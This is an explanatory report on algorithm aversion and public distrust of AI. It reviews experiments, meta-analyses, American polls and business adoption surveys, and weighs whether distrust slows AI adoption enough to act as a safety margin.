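# Public distrust of AI judgment as a brake on adoption and a margin of safety

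## What is algorithm aversion, and why might it count as a safety margin?

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's, even where the algorithm does as well or better. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing human forecasts with statistical formulas on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. Experts who heard about such results tended to doubt them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this pattern in *Algorithm Aversion*, using "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. Researchers have since asked whether people show the same aversion to AI systems.

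Much of this research treats the aversion as a harmful mistake and looks for ways to correct it. But a society that is slow to hand its decisions to AI has more time to find out how AI fails. On that view, public distrust is a safety margin that lowers the chance or size of harm, though nobody designed it for that purpose. The view depends on several separate claims that are easy to confuse, so it helps to begin with what people in the experiments did.

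### Two founding experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies using two forecasting tasks. In one, participants played a business school admissions officer. They saw application data on real MBA students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile in the class on an index of grades, classmates' respect, employer prestige and career success two years after graduation. In the other, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population rank and the number of major airports. For each task the researchers built a statistical model from the same variables the participants saw, and the model was more accurate both times. Its forecasts for the students correlated with their real outcomes at 0.53, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. The participants' average error was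 15–29% higher than the model's on students and 90–97% higher on airline passengers.

Four of the five studies split people at random into four groups before the real forecasts began. One group made practice forecasts and saw how accurate their own were. Another saw only the model's record, a third saw both records, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus (in one study, the choice was between the model's and another participant's).

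In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, and overall they bet on the human most of the time. Of the 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results, 610 (83%) had seen the model beat the human. Even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, though in one study the difference was not statistically significant. The drop was not always large. In the biggest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had.

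Dietvorst and colleagues favour the explanation that people tolerate a model's errors less than a human's. Confidence in the model fell once people saw it err, while confidence in the human forecaster mostly held up, although the human's errors were larger. Participants had overestimated both. In the biggest study, control participants guessed that the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would place about 17, but the actual figures were 6 and 2. Yet seeing the results made people less willing to bet on the model, and not less willing to bet on the human forecasts. Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested that people may take a machine's error as proof of a bad rule and a person's error as something practice will fix.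 Dietvorst told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, that the team had expected the reverse, that people would come to trust the model as they grew familiar with it.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency: giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave it the name. In most of their experiments participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a second estimate. The measure is the weight of advice:

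weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first guesses 100, hears advice of 140 and settles on 120. They have moved 20 out of a possible 40, so the weight is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the person adopted it outright. Someone advised by one randomly chosen stranger would generally do best to split the difference, at 0.5, but people usually move only 0.30 to 0.35 of the way.

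In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound off the truth. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, others that an algorithm had computed it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. People gave the estimate a mean weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to participants. They also gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a professional society for the study of judgment, to predict the attraction result. On average, the researchers expected people to give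 more weight to the advice labeled as human.

The two papers mostly address different questions, although their findings look like opposites and other writers have sometimes cited the earlier one as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Participants in the studies by Logg and colleagues never learned how well the algorithm had done, whereas the effect in the 2015 studies appears after people see it err. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without any performance record, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm to another participant and 66% preferred it to themselves. The 2015 control groups had also either favoured the model or split about evenly. Together, the results suggest that people start out willing to use algorithms, lose confidence in them after seeing mistakes, and trust their own judgment more than a stranger's.

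Appreciation is also different from calibrated trust, which means relying on a system according to how accurate it is on the task at hand. In a further experiment, the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people, so participants who wanted to be accurate should have dropped their own guesses entirely. Instead, they gave the algorithm's estimate a mean weight of 0.34. Both papers also studied regression formulas and averages, whereas chatbots converse and explain themselves. Later experiments, and the meta-analyses that pool them, have to show how far the findings apply to chatbots.

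### What counts as distrust

Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared the American public with a sample from the military academy at West Point, counted any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rate was 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for West Point, and in both groups it exceeded the rate at which people accepted incorrect advice. But this measure would also count someone who ignores every adviser, human or machine, as averse to algorithms. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) extend the term to "softer" cases, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence about whether the human or the algorithm performs better.

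Lombrozo doubted that "aversion" was the right word. A person can prefer Thai food to Indian food without being averse to Indian food, and participants who trust their own forecasts may simply believe that they are running a better algorithm. Dietvorst's later work with Soaham Bharti partly supports her doubt. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people may not mind algorithms as such; they gamble on human forecasts because these vary more and so have a better chance of being exceptionally accurate. Sunstein and Gaffe list other possible causes, including a wish for control, moral qualms and a belief that humans have unique skills.

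The cause of the distrust affects how easily it would go away. If people mainly want some control, giving them a little may be enough. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment by Dietvorst's group and found that 73.9% of participants chose to rely on a model when they could adjust its forecasts within limits, compared with 51.1% when they could not. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect.

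Public debate conflates aversion to AI judgment with disapproval of AI and with non-use. Aversion is a preference for acting on a person's answer rather than an AI's. Disapproval is a negative view of the technology, its makers or its effects on society. Non-use means not using AI, for whatever reason. A teacher who thinks the AI companies are reckless may still plan her lessons with a chatbot. A surveyor with no opinion about AI may never use it because his firm hasn't bought any. A patient who would much rather have a doctor's view than a computer's may still get the computer's view through the doctor. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to tolerate algorithms more readily when, as in this case, the algorithm is out of sight.

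A poll that finds people worried about AI is weak evidence that they reject its advice, and a low adoption figure is weak evidence of distrust. Even direct questions about trust are weak evidence of how people will act. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) cite an older survey in which people trusted a human expert more than an algorithm on 77% of the tasks they rated. They also cite work in behavioural economics showing that attitudes stated in questionnaires do not predict behaviour. Measuring reliance, meaning how far people act on AI advice, therefore requires observing what they do.

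### The safety-margin argument

Diffusion, the spread of AI into use by people, firms and governments, is distinct from frontier development, the building of the most capable new models. A hospital that turns down a diagnostic system slows diffusion slightly, but the developer's next training run goes ahead on schedule. Developers can also use a new model inside the company, including for AI research, before any customer can decide whether to trust it. The two processes are linked mainly through money, since sales help pay for new models. How strong the link is remains an empirical question.

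The argument that distrust provides a safety margin then has five premises:

1. People distrust AI judgment and will go on doing so.
2. This distrust slows the adoption of AI.
3. Slower adoption leaves time that institutions and researchers will use.
4. The distrust falls on the uses that matter.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the benefits forgone.

The first premise includes a claim about the present and a claim about the future, and someone could accept only the claim about the present. Distrust might fade as people get used to AI. Cade Massey, Dietvorst's co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that his wife had long resisted a navigation app but was coming to accept it as its successes accumulated. Wide use might instead increase distrust, because more people would see more errors.

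The second premise moves the argument from individuals to the economy. Managers, hospital boards and government agencies decide on most large purchases, so the reluctance of customers, staff or voters has to influence them if it is to slow adoption. They may also find ways around that reluctance. Logg and colleagues mention Stitch Fix, a clothing company that uses both algorithmic and human judgment to pick clothes and puts a personal note from a stylist in each box.

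The third premise is that people will use the extra time to test systems, write standards, settle who is liable, and find out how models go wrong, because the delay is useful only if they do. Slower adoption in hospitals gives regulators more time to deal with the use of AI there. But researchers who study the dangers of the most capable models gain time only if frontier development also slows, or if slow diffusion limits the damage those models can do in the meantime.

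The fourth premise concerns whether distrust falls on the dangerous uses of AI. Distrust of film recommendations adds very little safety, but distrust of AI in charge of a power grid might add a good deal. Massey suspected that people grow more averse as the stakes rise, though he called his evidence only ancillary, and he meant the stakes for the user. Whether distrust also rises with dangers to society at large is a separate question. The fifth premise requires weighing two unlike quantities, a lower chance of rare and very large harms and steady losses from worse decisions, and any answer depends on how likely one thinks the large harms are.

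The conclusion needs all five. If the delay goes unused, the argument fails, however strong the evidence that people distrust AI. But the argument does not require the distrustful person to be right. Someone who rejects a good forecast makes a mistake by the standard of the 2015 experiments, and may still contribute to a delay that benefits everyone. Distrust could also protect people in other ways. Sceptical users may catch faulty output, and insisting on human judges and officials may slow gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

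### The case that distrust only forgoes benefits

The opposing view is that the same experiments show people losing out by rejecting algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues hold this view themselves, arguing that the aversion harms society at large because so many decisions require a forecast and algorithms nearly always forecast better. They cite Meehl's review and a meta-analysis from 2000 of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. If those margins hold in admissions offices, clinics and parole boards, refusing to use algorithms leads to worse decisions, often for patients or applicants who had no say in the choice.

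Expertise does not seem to protect against the loss. Logg and colleagues gave 70 national security professionals and 301 lay participants the same advice on one business question and two geopolitical ones. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals ended up less accurate than the lay group. Three questions are limited evidence about accuracy, and the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, not just algorithms. Still, a defender of the safety margin would hope that professionals like these could judge well when to reject advice.

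A more basic objection is that algorithm aversion does not depend on how dangerous a system is. In the 2015 studies, people rejected the model because they had seen it make ordinary mistakes, even though these were smaller than their own. People who react this way will reject a useful tool whose errors are frequent, visible and harmless, but trust a dangerous one whose errors are rare or hidden. On this view, anyone worried about a particular use of AI should restrict that use directly and help people rely on AI elsewhere, for instance by letting them adjust a model's output. Massey, who wants people to accept algorithms more readily, grants that some trepidation about using them in very important decisions is natural and understandable, and asks those who build the models to be humble about their errors.

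Moreover, delay holds back protective uses of AI as well as hazardous ones. If a hospital refuses a more accurate diagnostic model for five years, its patients get worse diagnoses during that time and gain nothing in return unless someone uses the delay to make AI safer.

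## Is distrust of AI growing or fading?

Experiments suggest that aversion to AI judgment shrank between the 2010s and the early 2020s, but polls of Americans suggest that disapproval of AI is higher than in 2021 and still rising among the young. These findings can both be right because experimenters mostly compared people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human doing the same job, while pollsters mostly asked what AI will do to society and whether its makers deserve trust.

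### Two decades of experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies after converting them to a common scale. The usual scale for experiments like these is Cohen's d:

d = (mean response to the AI − mean response to the human) / standard deviation of the responses

A negative d means that people responded less favourably to the AI. For example, if they give a human financial adviser an average rating of 5.0 on a seven-point scale and an AI adviser 4.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5, d is −0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

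*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants in studies of how consumers respond to AI. The mean d was −0.21, a small average aversion. In 95% of new studies of this kind, the true effect should fall between −1.20 and 0.78 (the prediction interval). A researcher running a new experiment could therefore find strong aversion or strong appreciation, depending on the task, the system and the human it is compared with.

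People minded AI more when the alternative was a human expert (mean −0.27) than when it was a non-expert (0.01). That fits the experiments by Logg and colleagues, who found appreciation when the rival adviser was a stranger with no special knowledge. People also minded AI less when it had limited autonomy (−0.05) than when it had extensive autonomy (−0.28). The field of use and the quality of the AI's performance mattered too.

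The studies appeared between 2002 and 2023, long enough to look for a trend. The researchers grouped them by period and separated judgments of competence from feelings and from behaviour:

| Period of publication | All responses | Judgments of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
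| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onward | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Judgments of competence changed most steadily, and in the latest period participants on average rated the AI about as competent as the human. Their feelings and behaviour also became less negative, but a small aversion remained in both. Behaviour matters most for the safety-margin argument, because a person who accepts that an AI is competent but still goes to a human slows its adoption. The behaviour column probably overstates how much actual behaviour it covers. The researchers classed 131 effects as behavioural responses but counted only 67 as measures of behaviour, so many of the rest presumably record what people said they would do.

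Each period in the table contains different studies of different systems, rather than the same people followed over time, so some of the shift may come from researchers choosing new things to test. The oldest period also has only 14 effects, compared with 300 in the latest. The series ends just as chatbots arrive. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and articles published in 2023 often report data from a year or more before, so few of these participants were judging the kind of system that people now use every day.

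The researchers also argue that resistance to AI is often an artifact of study methods, since effects shrank overall as studies came closer to real life. The separate comparisons support this only weakly. Aversion was a little smaller when participants had something at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but slightly larger in field settings (−0.25 against −0.21). None of these differences was statistically significant.

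Aversion was about twice as strong when the design had people judge both an AI and a human as when they judged only one of them (−0.38 against −0.19). A patient choosing between a doctor and a diagnostic app can compare the two, but someone reading an AI summary in search results sees only the summary and may never think about who else could have written it. If AI mostly reaches people in the second way, they will have fewer occasions to act on a preference for humans.

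### Why people prefer one or the other

A second large meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), covered 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that results vary so much because they depend on whether people see the AI as more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the decision calls for attention to them as individuals. People preferred the AI when they saw it as more capable and individual attention as unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred the human (d = −0.50).

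Whether people preferred AI depended on more than how capable they thought it was. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports an analysis that splits tasks at the median on both perceived AI capability and the perceived importance of personal treatment. Where AI rated high on capability, people favored it if personal treatment seemed unimportant (d = 0.20) but were averse to it if personal treatment seemed important (d = −0.36). Aversion was strongest (d = −0.70) where AI rated low on capability and personal treatment seemed unimportant. The researchers also tested what is perhaps the more obvious explanation, how much logic or emotion a task involves, but it did not predict when people would prefer AI.

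If the explanation holds, better AI will remove only part of the aversion. A patient who comes to believe that a model reads scans more accurately than a radiologist has one less reason to insist on the radiologist. But she may still want someone to consider her own case, and greater accuracy won't change that unless she also comes to believe that the model takes her individual circumstances into account.

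Like the other meta-analysis, this one contains almost nothing about modern chatbots, because its studies, which include both of the founding experiments, date from 2000 to 2022. The two papers also disagree about robots. *Not all AI is created equal* found the most negative responses to robots and other embodied AI, although only 13 of its effects concerned robots. The *Psychological Bulletin* paper found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. Relying on either paper for such details is risky, but both found that aversion depends heavily on the situation and is greater when the same people judge both the human and the AI.

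### What Americans tell pollsters

The longest of the recent poll series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Since 2021 it has asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share who are mainly excited halved from 18% to 9% over five years. The share who are mainly concerned changed as follows:

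| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, young adults have become much more worried and people aged 50 to 64 less so. These changes roughly cancel out, so the total has stayed between 50% and 52%.

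*Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from Gallup's series with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In 2025, it might have been reasonable to conclude that people were getting used to AI. Adults under 30 again moved most, with the share rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. About half of all adults (52%) still say AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

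Polls that report no middle answer get starker results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Quinnipiac drew a new sample each time, so the polls don't track individuals, but the totals suggest that much of the shift came from people who previously had no opinion, and less of it from people who had expected more good.

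The most consistent change is that more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% in one year, and Quinnipiac found a rise from 56% to 70%. People are less worried about their own jobs, but 30% of employed adults in Quinnipiac's survey were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%.

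Distrust of the institutions around AI is growing as well. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and that about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Văn hóa, cites a Gallup finding that 41% of Americans have little or no confidence in large technology companies, up from 32% a year earlier and 24% in 2020. That low confidence may have many causes other than AI, but in another poll cited in the same report, 69% distrusted AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the same share that distrusted big technology companies to act in their customers' interest.

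Answers to Gallup's question about business have changed less. The share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, but remained above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread unease about AI, though most of them cannot show a trend. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a poll that the AP ran with the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Pew had found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, but its poll also had a "not sure" category, which accounted for 16%, so the similar figures do not prove that opinion stayed the same.

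Wording affects poll results even more when the question is about catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In a poll the following month by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so the two results are more compatible than they look.

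One recent result points the other way. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. That is a large swing for one month, and it came while the heads of AI companies were publicly calling for a slower pace. It might be the start of a recovery in AI's image or just noise. A single monthly change cannot outweigh several annual series, though those series would be slow to show a real change in opinion.

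### Use without trust

More people took up AI while these attitudes hardened. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in eleven months, and the share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed its question between those two surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but its figure for ChatGPT use rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025 under the older wording.

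In Quinnipiac's March survey, 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, about the same as the year before. Another 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% said "hardly ever".

Not all of those people are necessarily averse to AI. Someone who thinks a chatbot is reliable only some of the time may be describing it accurately, if it answers well on common subjects and invents details on obscure ones. A person can use such a system and still doubt it, and calibrated trust would require both. The answer also doesn't show how often the same person trusts a newspaper or a relative.

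People who use AI more often tend to trust it more, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In November 2025, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in the information it gave them, as did 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC infers that trust and use reinforce each other. If so, trust may grow with practice. But a survey taken at one moment can't show whether using AI builds trust or people who already trusted AI were the first to take it up.

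Comparing NORC's and Quinnipiac's surveys gives a rough way to tell these apart. NORC measured trust only in November, but it measured use in both April and November, and the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% over that period. If people at each level of use had the trust that NORC found at that level in November, the change in use alone would have raised overall trust from about 43% to 50%. Quinnipiac's figures cover roughly the same period and show hardly any rise in trust. This does not refute the idea that practice builds trust, because Quinnipiac asked about a higher level of trust ("most of the time" rather than "some trust") and its margin of error is ±3.3 points. But it suggests that many newcomers took up AI without coming to trust it as earlier users did, or that something offset the effect.

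Quinnipiac also asked a question that comes close to the definition of algorithm aversion. It told people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 14% then wanted to rely solely on the human and 3% solely on the AI, while 81% chose a combination of the two. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of low trust in AI. Respondents could equally have held the sensible view that two readers catch more than one, or wanted somebody to talk to about the result. Only a minority rejected the better algorithm outright, at least when they could have a human as well.

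### Which distrust is fading

The best evidence that the two trends can occur together comes from one survey. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. In each case, more people came to see AI as about equal to a person, but few came to see it as better. Over the same three years, the share of young adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% to 47%. Among all adults, that share hardly changed, because it fell until 2025 and then rose by about as much.

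So doubts about AI's competence seem to have kept declining into the chatbot period, though more slowly than in the experiments. Americans still rate AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years, and their view of its hiring recommendations did not improve at all. The hiring result fits the *Psychological Bulletin* explanation, since applicants plausibly want someone to consider them as individuals, but medical advice is at least as personal and views of AI did improve there.

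Growing respect for AI's abilities may even increase disapproval of it. A worker who thinks AI is useless has little reason to expect it to replace her. As AI looks more capable, job losses seem more plausible, and worry about them has risen in all three polling series. If that is part of the cause, further improvements could make people more willing to accept AI's answers and more hostile to its spread. The polls do not test this link directly, and young adults have other complaints too, including AI's effect on creativity and human connection.

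People also judge AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on themselves. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50% called it good for them personally. Pew found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports widespread dislike of AI companies and their leaders alongside regular use of AI, including for questions about health and budgeting.

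People are becoming less likely to believe that an AI does a given job worse than a person would. But they increasingly disapprove of AI's expected effects, especially on work, and of the companies and officials in charge of it. Many also want a human involved even when the AI is better, though no data series yet shows whether that wish is growing or fading. The evidence that people doubt AI's ability less comes from a long run of experiments, mostly done before chatbots, and is supported by modest shifts in one poll. The evidence of growing disapproval is more recent and comes from several pollsters, but all of them surveyed Americans, and disapproval has already reversed direction once since 2023.

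This weakens the first premise of the safety-margin argument, that distrust of AI's judgment will last. A defender could base the argument on disapproval instead, which looks more durable, but disapproval may not keep people from using AI. Disapproval has risen fastest among young adults, who are also the heaviest users. In NORC's November survey, 73% of them used AI in their personal lives.

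## How much does distrust slow the use of AI?

AI use has grown quickly despite distrust, and most companies that haven't adopted it say they have no use for it. Distrust matters more to individuals, at least in the United States, where people who rarely use AI cite trust as a reason more often than lack of interest or access. No study has measured how much faster AI would have spread without distrust. For American adults, a rough calculation with generous assumptions puts the delay at less than a year, and it could be close to zero.

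### How fast use is growing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about twice the company's February figure. This count measures how widely ChatGPT has spread, but it is very weak evidence of how much people rely on it, because a weekly user may ask one question or several hundred.

The best series on American firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as writing advertisements or sorting tax records. By that measure, according to the Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI "in any business function", and the share was 17.3%. The jump between the two series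 comes largely from the change in wording. On the new question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

Those percentages give a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by number of employees, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. It also found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

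AI use has grown similarly in other countries. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that the share of firms with ten or more employees using AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, although only 10% of the firms using AI said they used it extensively. In Canada, the share of businesses using AI rose from 6.1% to 19.2% in two years.

AI adoption has paused at times. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the old Census question that the employment-weighted share of firms using AI had fallen by a percentage point to 11% in late 2025. But firms do not seem to have abandoned their plans. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. If distrust had changed managers' minds during those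 months, adoption should have fallen short of the plans.

The use of AI has grown fast, but it might have grown faster without distrust. Non-users' reasons for not using AI give some indication of how much faster.

### Why some people rarely use AI

The most direct evidence on individuals comes from *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman. In October 2025, the firm surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries and asked those who used AI less than once a month why they did not use it more. Respondents could choose several reasons.

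| Reason for rarely using AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Any trust issue** | 70% | 43% |
| Worry about how AI companies use their data | 36% | 19% |
| Worry about whether their data is protected | 44% | 28% |
| Do not trust AI technology | 43% | 5% |
| **Any lack of motivation or access** | 55% | 40% |
| No interest in AI | 31% | 5% |
| No need for AI | 33% | 17% |
| No opportunity to use AI | 16% | 23% |
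| **Any intimidation** | 12% | 15% |

Andrew Ng, the founder of the online school DeepLearning.AI, cites the 70% figure in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It* as evidence that distrust makes individuals slow to adopt AI. The figure overstates how many people doubt AI's judgment, because people who worry about their data may still think AI's answers are excellent. The closest measure of that doubt is the 43% who said they do not trust AI technology, though some of them may have been thinking of the companies that make it. That answer also accounts for most of the difference from China, where hardly any rare users chose it and lack of opportunity was a bigger obstacle.

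The 43% can give a rough upper limit on how many Americans distrust keeps away from AI altogether. NORC found that 38% of American adults never used AI in their personal lives in November 2025. If 43% of them distrusted the technology and would all have used it otherwise, distrust would account for about 16 of those 38 percentage points. The true number is probably lower, because many people gave more than one reason, and someone who also has no need for a chatbot won't start using one just because their distrust goes away.

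Comparisons between countries give only weak evidence of how much distrust slows the use of AI. Edelman found that 87% of people in China trusted AI and 60% of employees used it at work at least weekly, against 32% and 37% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and the pattern disappears among the three Western countries in the survey. Trust was 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States, while weekly use at work was 38%, 37% and 37%. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which the ONS summarises, even found more workers using generative AI in the United States (43%) than in Britain (36%), and fewer still in Germany. Trust may also be partly a result of use. Edelman's *Familiarity breeds trust in AI* describes hands-on experience as the fastest route to trust.

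Two of Edelman's other findings are weaker than they sound. Edelman reports that 49% of Americans "reject" the growing use of AI and 17% "embrace" it, compared with 10% and 54% in China. Respondents chose from five labels, "resistant", "hesitant", "comfortable", "enthusiastic" and "passionate", and Edelman counted the hesitant as rejecting AI. Edelman also claims that trust powers AI adoption, but in the statistical model it presents with that claim, trust is a top driver of enthusiasm about AI, not of use, and plenty of people use AI without being enthusiastic about it.

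### What companies say holds them back

Firms' answers in surveys about obstacles to using AI depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith uses a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 to describe North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months. She notes that the state closely tracks the nation. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports a telephone survey, conducted for the UK's technology ministry, of 3,500 British firms with at least five employees. Do, Sood and Johnston's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) uses answers from 9,251 Canadian businesses. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, for firms that had considered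 AI and did not use it.

| Survey | Firms | No use for AI | Skills or knowledge | Cost | Closest to distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | No plans to use AI | 63% | 22% | 7% | Privacy or security 22% |
| DSIT | All | 71% | 60% | 23% | Ethical concerns 22%; unclear regulation 28% |
| Do and colleagues | All | 40% | – | 10.6% | Privacy or cybersecurity 13.4% |
| BCCI | Considered AI, did not use it | – | 70% | – | Unclear legal consequences 54%; data protection 53% |

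Most firms outside the European sample saw no use for AI, so they stopped before trust became an issue. The firms that had seriously considered AI and held back were much more worried about law and data. But these worries are not algorithm aversion, because a company that does not know who pays for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to wait however good it thinks the system is.

DSIT also asked the British firms how significant their obstacles were. Of the firms with ethical concerns, 80% called them a significant barrier, the highest rate for any obstacle. Of the firms that had found no use for AI, 62% called that a significant barrier. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives a rough comparison, which suggests that ethical concerns significantly held back about 18% of all firms and the lack of a use about 44%. The 18% includes firms worried about job losses or the loss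 of human contact, which are objections to AI rather than doubts about its answers.

None of these surveys gave firms the option of answering that they don't trust AI's output. A manager who thinks AI is unreliable may well say that it doesn't apply to her business, so the firms that reported having no use for AI probably include some that distrust it. In DSIT's follow-up interviews with 100 firms, those not using AI were more likely to express a lack of trust, often because they had little idea how it would work in their business. But most of the firms interviewed said that concerns about trust had not stopped or delayed their adoption of AI. The ONS likewise found that firms reported employees' concerns as an obstacle less often than cost or a shortage of expertise.

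Worry about AI can also be high where use is high. In Canada, information and cultural industries had the highest rate of AI use (42%) and were also the most likely to report privacy or cybersecurity as a barrier (31%). Among businesses with 100 or more employees, 30% reported that barrier, compared with 12% of those with fewer than five. Firms may discover these problems only when they start using AI. If so, caution would limit which tasks they give it, and that effect would not show up in a count of firms using AI.

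Customers' distrust of AI affects companies through sales. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that 23% of small American businesses had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. Businesses can therefore benefit commercially from avoiding AI, or at least from keeping it out of sight. In the same survey, 74% of the businesses used AI at least occasionally, often for bookkeeping and marketing, so some of them could sell human work to customers while using AI for internal tasks.

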